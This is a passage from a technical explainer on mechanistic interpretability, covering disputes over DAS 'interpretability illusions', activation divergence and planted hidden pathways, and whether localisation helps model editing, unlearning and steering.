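| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

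Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of the effect. This removal should have made little difference if the direction carried the position signal. Patching all the neurons also slightly strengthened the right answer. Overfitting doesn't explain these results, because the test sentences used new names and templates. DAS found a direction with a larger effect even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the layer doesn't need to have learned anything about names.

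The residual stream direction passed the same tests. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.03.

Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching at *bottlenecks*, which a signal must pass through. The residual stream at the final token is a bottleneck, but an MLP layer is not, because a signal can bypass it by staying in the residual stream. They also recommend checking which components write to a subspace and which read from it, as they did for the residual stream direction.

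They expect misleading directions to be common. If two components communicate through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them probably has one direction that can write the same signal and another, in the null space of the layer's output weights, that varies with the signal. DAS can produce a misleading direction by combining the two. Their direct evidence comes from the name task and from factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

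### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call these directions interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

Wu and colleagues argue that the null-space test would also reject directions that everyone considers genuine. In the three-unit network, the direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They patch along this remainder and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

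This result depends on the remainder's length, which is only 0.45. A patch along a vector of that length makes a fifth of the change that a vector of length 1 would make. If we stretch the remainder to length 1, as the definition of a one-dimensional patch requires, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore makes the genuine direction look better, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would look even worse.

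The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so removing the null-space part doesn't force every direction to give the same result. I think the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is therefore still good evidence.

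Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6% of the time and their own work with DAS on Alpaca reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a behaviour, and that three components with an effect this size would together change the answer. Both points seem right to me. An analyst relying on IIA would have discarded the MLP direction, but one relying on the logit difference could easily have reported it as an important part of the circuit.

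The deeper disagreement is about what the patch reveals. Wu and colleagues consider it normal for a representation to extend into the null space, because inputs naturally cause variation that later weights ignore. They also point out that one can describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, with two copies of the input that normally cancel. On this view, the patch changes one of the copies and reveals structure that the network already has.

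Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy network can be described this way. They find the description implausible for GPT-2, because strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly and because the effect appears even with random weights. Either way, the patch shows only that the direction *can* control the answer. The −8% from patching all the neurons is evidence that the model doesn't normally use it.

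Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Activations that no input produces

Misleading directions are a special case of a problem that Grant and colleagues call *divergence*, where the altered activation is unlike those the model produces naturally. They prove that divergence is hard to avoid when swapping individual coordinates, such as neurons.

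Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r, measured from its centre. Two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

This point is outside the disc. For any convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, swapping enough coordinates between enough pairs of activations will eventually create an activation outside the shape, because only in such a box can every value of one coordinate occur with every value of the others.

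Grant and colleagues measured divergence in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for Boundless DAS, SAE reconstructions, and *mean-difference patching*, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions.

They used the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

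### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless to most claims if it does not affect later layers. In the three-unit network, no input produces the hidden values (100, 0, 1), but the output is still 1 because h₁ has no effect.

Harmful divergence, which Grant and colleagues call *pernicious*, activates a hidden pathway. In their example, a small network sums the activations of three units and predicts class A if the total is positive. They add the mean difference between the classes to two activations from class B.

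| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, example 1, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, example 2, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the prediction to class A. In example 2, the change comes from unit 1, which real class A inputs also activate, but in example 1 it comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The same patch can therefore use the normal mechanism on one input and a hidden pathway on another, and the predictions alone don't show which one it used.

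A patch can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. A signal of strength 0.8 is normally too weak to make the network predict C, but it does so after the patch for example 1. An experiment that kept the signal below 0.75 would not reveal this effect.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that adding the mean difference makes the network predict class A, it doesn't matter which unit is responsible.

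The extra term that Grant and colleagues add to the training of DAS, to reduce divergence, is a *counterfactual latent* (CL) loss. In the earlier addition example, a swap was supposed to set X + Y to 9 while leaving Z at 3. Some ordinary inputs already have these values, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). The researchers average the activations for such inputs to get a target, h_CL, and penalise the swapped activation ĥ for differing from it:

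CL loss = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In a synthetic task with ten classes, applying a version of this loss only to the subspaces that carry the variables lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 with ordinary DAS training to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Across 30 trained maps, those with more divergence tended to do worse on classes outside their training data.

The CL loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and that they have no general method for distinguishing harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

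### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Testing such a method is difficult because nobody knows which successful interventions in a real model used the wrong mechanism. In a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen solve this by adding hidden pathways themselves. Each pathway responds to a direction in a later layer, but only when the activation along that direction exceeds a threshold set slightly above its highest value on their test prompts. The pathways are therefore inactive on those prompts and don't change the model's answers.

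The researchers run each intervention twice, once with the pathways switched on and once with them off. If a patch meant to change "are" to "is" succeeds only with the pathways on, the result is a *wrong-mechanism success*.

They planted four types of pathway. The first consists of new neurons, the second drives a single existing neuron, and the third spreads the same drive over 64 existing neurons. The fourth, called *in-range*, spreads it over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

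They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total on GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The table shows how well different measures distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from other successes. Scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and each range covers both tasks and all four models.

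| Measure | New, single-neuron and 64-neuron pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

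The first three rows measure how unusual the patched activation itself is. Local-PCA distance measures how far the patched activation is from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, and Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Grant and colleagues' test takes the part of the patched activation that lies off such a surface, adds it to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

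Nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances were mostly no better than chance at distinguishing genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. On the "he" or "she" task, they were worse than chance for every model, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger change. A researcher who discarded the most unusual activations could therefore discard mainly genuine successes.

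### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of its activations in natural runs that gave the same answer. They then repeat the patched run, *clamping* every neuron to its range, so that a neuron above its usual maximum goes back down to that maximum. The score is

(logit difference − logit difference after clamping) / typical natural logit difference

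where a positive logit difference favours the answer that the patched run gave. Any negative score counts as zero. With invented numbers, suppose the patched run favours "is" by 4.0, the clamped run favours it by 0.5, and a typical natural run favours its answer by 3.0. The score is 3.5/3.0, or about 1.2, so unusually active neurons supplied more than a typical run's whole preference. If the patch had changed only directions that later layers ignore, clamping would have made no difference.

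The test did well on the first three types of pathway, but Liu and Chen warn against overinterpreting this result. Those pathways push individual neurons outside their natural range, which is what the test is meant to detect. For new neurons, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

In-range pathways are a harder test, and clamping scored 0.39–0.70 on them in the three larger models. A second version first moves each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to nearby natural ones. This raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and for subject–verb agreement in Qwen. On the "he" or "she" task, it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where none of the measures worked reliably. Liu and Chen regard the in-range case as unsolved.

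### DAS prefers the easier route

The benchmark, where the right answer is known, also confirms that DAS selects hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with one of the first three types of pathway, those pathways supplied most of the preference in 81–100% of the cases where DAS succeeded on "he" or "she".

The share was much lower for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 (0.2–7%), where the model's own signal is strong, but it reached 47–76% in Qwen. So even when a model has a good mechanism for a task, DAS may find another route because that route is easier to use.

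They also trained a restricted version of DAS, which could use neither the direction ordinary DAS had found nor the 32 directions in which activations vary most. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2, this version still succeeded on 12–26% of examples, and the planted pathways were responsible for all of these successes.

Liu and Chen penalised DAS during training for producing unusual activity in later MLP layers. This helped when the normal mechanism was available. They have tested the penalty only on GPT-2, where it reduced the share of "he" or "she" successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did much less for restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways.

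### Choosing a safeguard

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold at the patched layer | Very unusual activations | Pathways that a small change sets off |
| Penalty on unusual later activity | DAS directions that use a shortcut instead of the normal mechanism | Shortcuts when the normal mechanism is unavailable |
| Swapping independent subspaces | Combinations of values that never occur together | Dependence that remains between the subspaces |
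| Clamping later neurons | Neurons outside their natural range | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |

Distance thresholds are the easiest to apply but have the weakest support. The *reward-lens* library flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmful if the patch had a large effect and harmless if it had a small one. A successful patch has a large effect by definition, so its label depends on distance alone. Distance thresholds also produce many false alarms. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set a threshold for each of three distance measures to catch 90% of harmful cases. These thresholds also flagged 93–100% of the harmless cases.

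The CL loss has a related weakness, because it measures divergence at the patched layer, where distance was an unreliable indicator. Liu and Chen's penalty applies to later layers, which may be why it redirected DAS so effectively.

Independent subspaces address the cause of divergence more directly. If the parts vary independently, every value of one part can occur with every value of the rest, so swapping is safe. Huang and Hahn's method searches for subspaces that are as independent as possible and merges any two that remain strongly related. In the three-unit network, h₁ and h₃ always have the same value, so the method should keep them together. Swapping both gives (5, 0, 5), which is what the input 5 produces. The search also doesn't use the model's output, so it doesn't reward combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one. In a language model, however, the subspaces will be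 only approximately independent.

These safeguards miss different problems, so it makes sense to combine them. A researcher using DAS could patch the residual stream, repeat the patch without the part that later components ignore, and then clamp later neurons to their normal range on the successful examples. If the effect survives, a hidden pathway is less likely, though one that keeps neurons within their normal range could still be responsible.

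### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how often models have such pathways naturally. Liu and Chen therefore also applied the clamping test to the original four models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1.

For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for every model and task, and zero in Qwen. In Pythia 6.9B, restricted DAS still succeeded on 24–33% of examples after Liu and Chen excluded the direction that DAS had found and the single direction of greatest variation. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1, although restricted DAS might be expected to turn up more cases. Liu and Chen think the model's normal signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

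The results differed in Qwen, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement and 10 of 71 on "he" or "she" scored above 1 with the same exclusions. All of them came from patches at the final token in layer 20, where ordinary patches produced no such cases. The patches had pushed the responsible neurons, which are normally active, beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the right answer for an unmodified model, and later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

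The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia may understate how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. When Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three types but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. If trained models contain in-range pathways, this check would have missed nearly all of them. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can't detect a hidden pathway that runs through attention.

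The results don't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu either. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider patching safer, rather than the neurons inside an MLP layer. The clamping test might also fail to detect the misleading MLP direction. Patching along that direction makes the layer write a position signal of a kind that the name movers normally read, so the later neurons might stay within their usual ranges.

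The evidence also comes from short template sentences and models of at most 7 billion parameters. For the residual stream of GPT-2 and Pythia, it suggests that successful patches rarely depend on individual neurons activating outside their usual range. It is still unknown how often they depend on unusual combinations of neurons, or how often the problem occurs inside MLP layers or in much larger models.

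## Using a located component to edit or steer a model

Even if a patch works through the model's normal mechanism, it changes only one run. Correcting a wrong fact permanently requires editing the model's weights, while changing a behaviour such as inventing answers might involve intervening on every run. For either purpose, the component with the largest patching effect is often no better a target than others, although it is the obvious choice.

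### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing, also used it to decide where their editing method, ROME, should change a model. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory. When the model reads the last token of a subject such as "Space Needle", the layer's neurons have activations k, and the layer adds Wk to the residual stream. ROME searches for a vector v* that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a change Δ to the matrix so that

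(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, because causal tracing had pointed to the earlier MLP layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit a particular fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine different layers. An edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. They scored it by

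rewrite score = (new probability of "Sweden" − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

and compared this with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer. If the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to rewrite there. The correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

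Part of the reason is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's vectors, a task that closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

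Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information builds up gradually in the residual stream. A fact that tracing finds at layer 18 might therefore be easy to rewrite at layer 6. They admit that this is puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly. They also argue that tracing measures where information about the fact is present during a run, while editing measures where a change can control the answer. On this view, a tracing result can be correct and still be useless for choosing which layer to edit.

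Tracing can also give inconsistent locations for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a preprint about a tool for exploring edits, reports that tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

In some models, tracing effects averaged over many facts are a better guide to where edits will work. In the June preprint *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They compared the average tracing effect at each depth with how well edits worked there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers after the tracing effect had faded. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the low correlation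 in Dream.

The 0.98 is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings, because average tracing effects can indicate a generally good region for editing even if the trace of one fact is little help in choosing where to edit that fact. Park and Jo still chose their layers by trying every group of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts. Even at a good layer, their basic edit often failed when the new answer was long. In LLaDA it succeeded for 59.5% of two-token answers but only 26.5% of four-token ones, because they had optimised the edit for a fully masked answer, while the model fills in the tokens gradually.

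### Where the effect appears and where training put the ability

A patch can have its largest effect at a component that only passes on another component's output. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model answer in capital letters by changing one early neuron, and a later, unchanged head carries that neuron's signal to the rest of the model. Copying the head's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original makes the original answer in capitals, and so does copying the neuron's weights. Copying the head's weights has no effect because they are the same in both models.

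*Weight Patching*, a preprint from April, turns this comparison into a method. It uses a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it, which has been trained to follow users' instructions.

1. Run the tuned model with and without an instruction, such as to write in capitals, and average the difference between its activations at one layer. The result is a direction that represents having taken up the instruction.
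2. Run the base model with the instruction and measure how closely its activation matches that direction.
3. Replace the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with those from the tuned model, and measure the match again.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between the two models the new weights close, as in activation patching.

On the capitals task in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to pick out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but transplanting those heads into the base model recovered little of it, and transplanting the neurons recovered much more. The neurons traced as inputs to the 20 most important heads overlapped by about half with those found by weight patching, which fits the idea that the heads pass on what the neurons produce.

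The method can only locate what differs between two models, so it can't locate a fact that both the base model and the tuned model store. The analysis was also limited to six kinds of instruction for which step 1 gave a reliable direction. The exact test is slow, taking about 20 days of computation to cover every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but only about half of its 1,000 top neurons matched those from the exact test.

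Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *LACUNA*, a July 2026 preprint, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues therefore planted facts in known places. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups, and restricted training on each group to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three existing methods for *unlearning* (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) and used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each method's changes picked out the weights where the facts had been planted.

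Boglioni and colleagues tested two methods for erasing email addresses from the smaller of their two models. The best existing method scored 0.515, and a simple method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915, but the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well. After the researchers retrained both models on other people's details and asked for each erased address up to 200 times, the simple method leaked fewer addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant.

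This experiment is evidence that knowing where a fact is stored can make its erasure last longer. It is weaker evidence that current methods would fail to locate knowledge in ordinary models, because ordinary training may not scatter a fact at random over individual weights as the experiment did.

### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the activations during every run:

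h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples of the desired behaviour minus the average on examples of the opposite.

Successful steering at a component does not prove that the behaviour is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined a method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds an average difference to their outputs. This worked much better at the chosen heads than at 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch replaced the averages with vectors trained to have the best possible effect, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were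 each enough to produce this effect alone.

The location therefore mattered for a simple edit but hardly at all for an optimised one. Several unrelated heads can each make the model truthful, so editing one of them successfully doesn't show that truthfulness normally comes from that head. The experiment doesn't test heads located by patching, because the original 16 were chosen using probes.

Steering is also unreliable. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that the same steering vector could have very different effects on different inputs, and that some vectors worked poorly after reasonable changes to the prompt. In 2025 AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models, compared steering with simpler alternatives on two Gemma models. Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second, while SAE latents were not competitive. These results are a reason to try prompting before steering, for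 example by asking the model for shorter answers.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* tests steering in a more realistic setting, with Qwen2.5 7B acting as a web agent that carries out tasks by clicking and typing on live websites. At each step the model received a list of the available actions, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that the page didn't have. A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of these errors but disrupted 7% of valid actions.

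Whether steering helps overall depends on how common the errors are. If the same rates held for 1,000 actions with 326 errors, steering would correct 277 errors and disrupt 47 valid actions, a large improvement. If the model made only 50 errors in 1,000 actions, steering would correct about 43 and disrupt about 67 valid actions. At these rates, steering disrupts more valid actions than it corrects errors whenever errors make up less than about 8% of actions.

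The direction also lost much of its effect after a minor change to how the prompt listed the actions. Changing particular components worked far worse than steering. The best of many combinations of heads and MLP layers corrected 8.9% of the errors and disrupted 2.4% of valid actions. Another combination corrected 5.9% but disrupted 27.6%.

The usual patching experiment was also hard to apply. Restoring activations showed that the list of actions influenced the choice, but not which property of the list was responsible. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history when noise hid the list. The researchers also could not easily make matched prompts. Removing the correct action from the list caused an error in only 38% of cases, and after that step the two runs were no longer comparable. They conclude that the computation is spread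 over many components and positions. Their direction partly corrects the error but does not explain it.

### Measuring side effects

If a researcher edits a model to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, the edit should hold when the question is reworded, and the model should still place other Spanish universities in Spain. Hase and colleagues measure the second requirement by how little the probability of "Sweden" changes on prompts about similar subjects. Other studies check whether the model still gives its original answer on such prompts.

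These scores mean little without the unedited model's score. After one set of edits, LLaDA gave the right answer on 19% of the prompts about similar subjects, but Park and Jo report that the unedited model scored 18%, so the low score is not evidence that the edits did damage.

Editing can also cause damage well beyond related facts. For this reason, *Moir* (2026), a preprint on knowledge editing, records each model's pre-editing scores on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, science, maths and programming.

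Steering can improve a model's score on the target measure by making the model less useful. For instance, a model that refuses to answer any questions never says anything false. Wang and Veitch therefore score models by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness. In a hypothetical example, a model that is 95% truthful and 40% informative would score 0.38, while one that is 80% truthful and 90% informative would score 0.72.

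How much damage an edit does depends partly on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (preprint, September 2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models whose representations overlapped less kept more of their other knowledge for a given amount of forgetting, as one would expect from superposition. Changing a correctly located component can therefore still damage other knowledge.

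### Findings that somebody can use

Orgad and colleagues (2026) observe that few interpretability findings have led to concrete improvements. They also object that the field has no evaluation criteria based on *actionability*, meaning whether someone can use a finding to improve a model. A fair test of localisation must check whether changing the located components works better than changing the same number of other components of the same kind. Otherwise, any benefit might come from changing fewer weights.

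*Where Identity Lives* (2026), an August preprint, passes this test. Its aim was to make models that process both images and text forget particular people. The researchers ranked the MLP layers by tracing effect and allowed unlearning to change only the top ones. Compared with the same training without this restriction, the model forgot more about the chosen people and kept more of its other knowledge. The control experiments support the location:

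| Layers that unlearning could change | Result |
|---|---|
| MLP layers with the largest tracing effects | Substantial forgetting, other knowledge mostly kept |
| MLP layers ranked in the middle | Too little forgetting |
| Lowest-ranked or random layers | Forgetting, but other knowledge collapsed |
| Attention layers | Hardly any forgetting |

The attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, so tracing alone would have suggested editing them. Attention may have been passing on information that the MLP layers stored about the people, much as the heads did in the weight-patching experiments. Tracing was useful here once the researchers had other evidence about which kind of layer to edit.

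*Weight Patching* merges models that specialise in code, maths and instruction following by giving each model more influence over the components where its weights mattered most. Averaged over six benchmarks, this beat every rival method in three of the four combinations tested.

Most of the advantage comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which measures instruction following and also supplied the tasks for the localisation experiments. When the team merged the code and instruction specialists, their method scored 54.0 on IFEval and the best rival 40.3. But in every combination, at least one rival had a higher average on the other five benchmarks. The localisation scores seem to have helped preserve instruction following, but they didn't make merging better in general. A control that assigned the same influences to random components would show how much the localisation contributed.

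A located component may also stop being a useful target after further training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (preprint, May 2026) warns against relying on a fixed map of important components while a model is still being trained. It found that gradient-based scores better predicted which components would matter later.

### Checks before relying on an edit

1. Make the same edit at other layers and at random components, and put equal effort into tuning each one.
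2. Compare the result with a prompt that asks for the change and with ordinary fine-tuning.
3. Test reworded prompts, new formats and, for an agent, tasks that take many steps.
4. Count the good outputs that the edit spoils, and weigh them against the errors it corrects at the rate those errors occur in real use.
5. Measure related facts and general abilities before and after the edit.
6. If the aim was to erase something, retrain the model briefly on similar material and check whether the erased knowledge returns.
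7. Repeat the localisation and these tests whenever the model receives further training.
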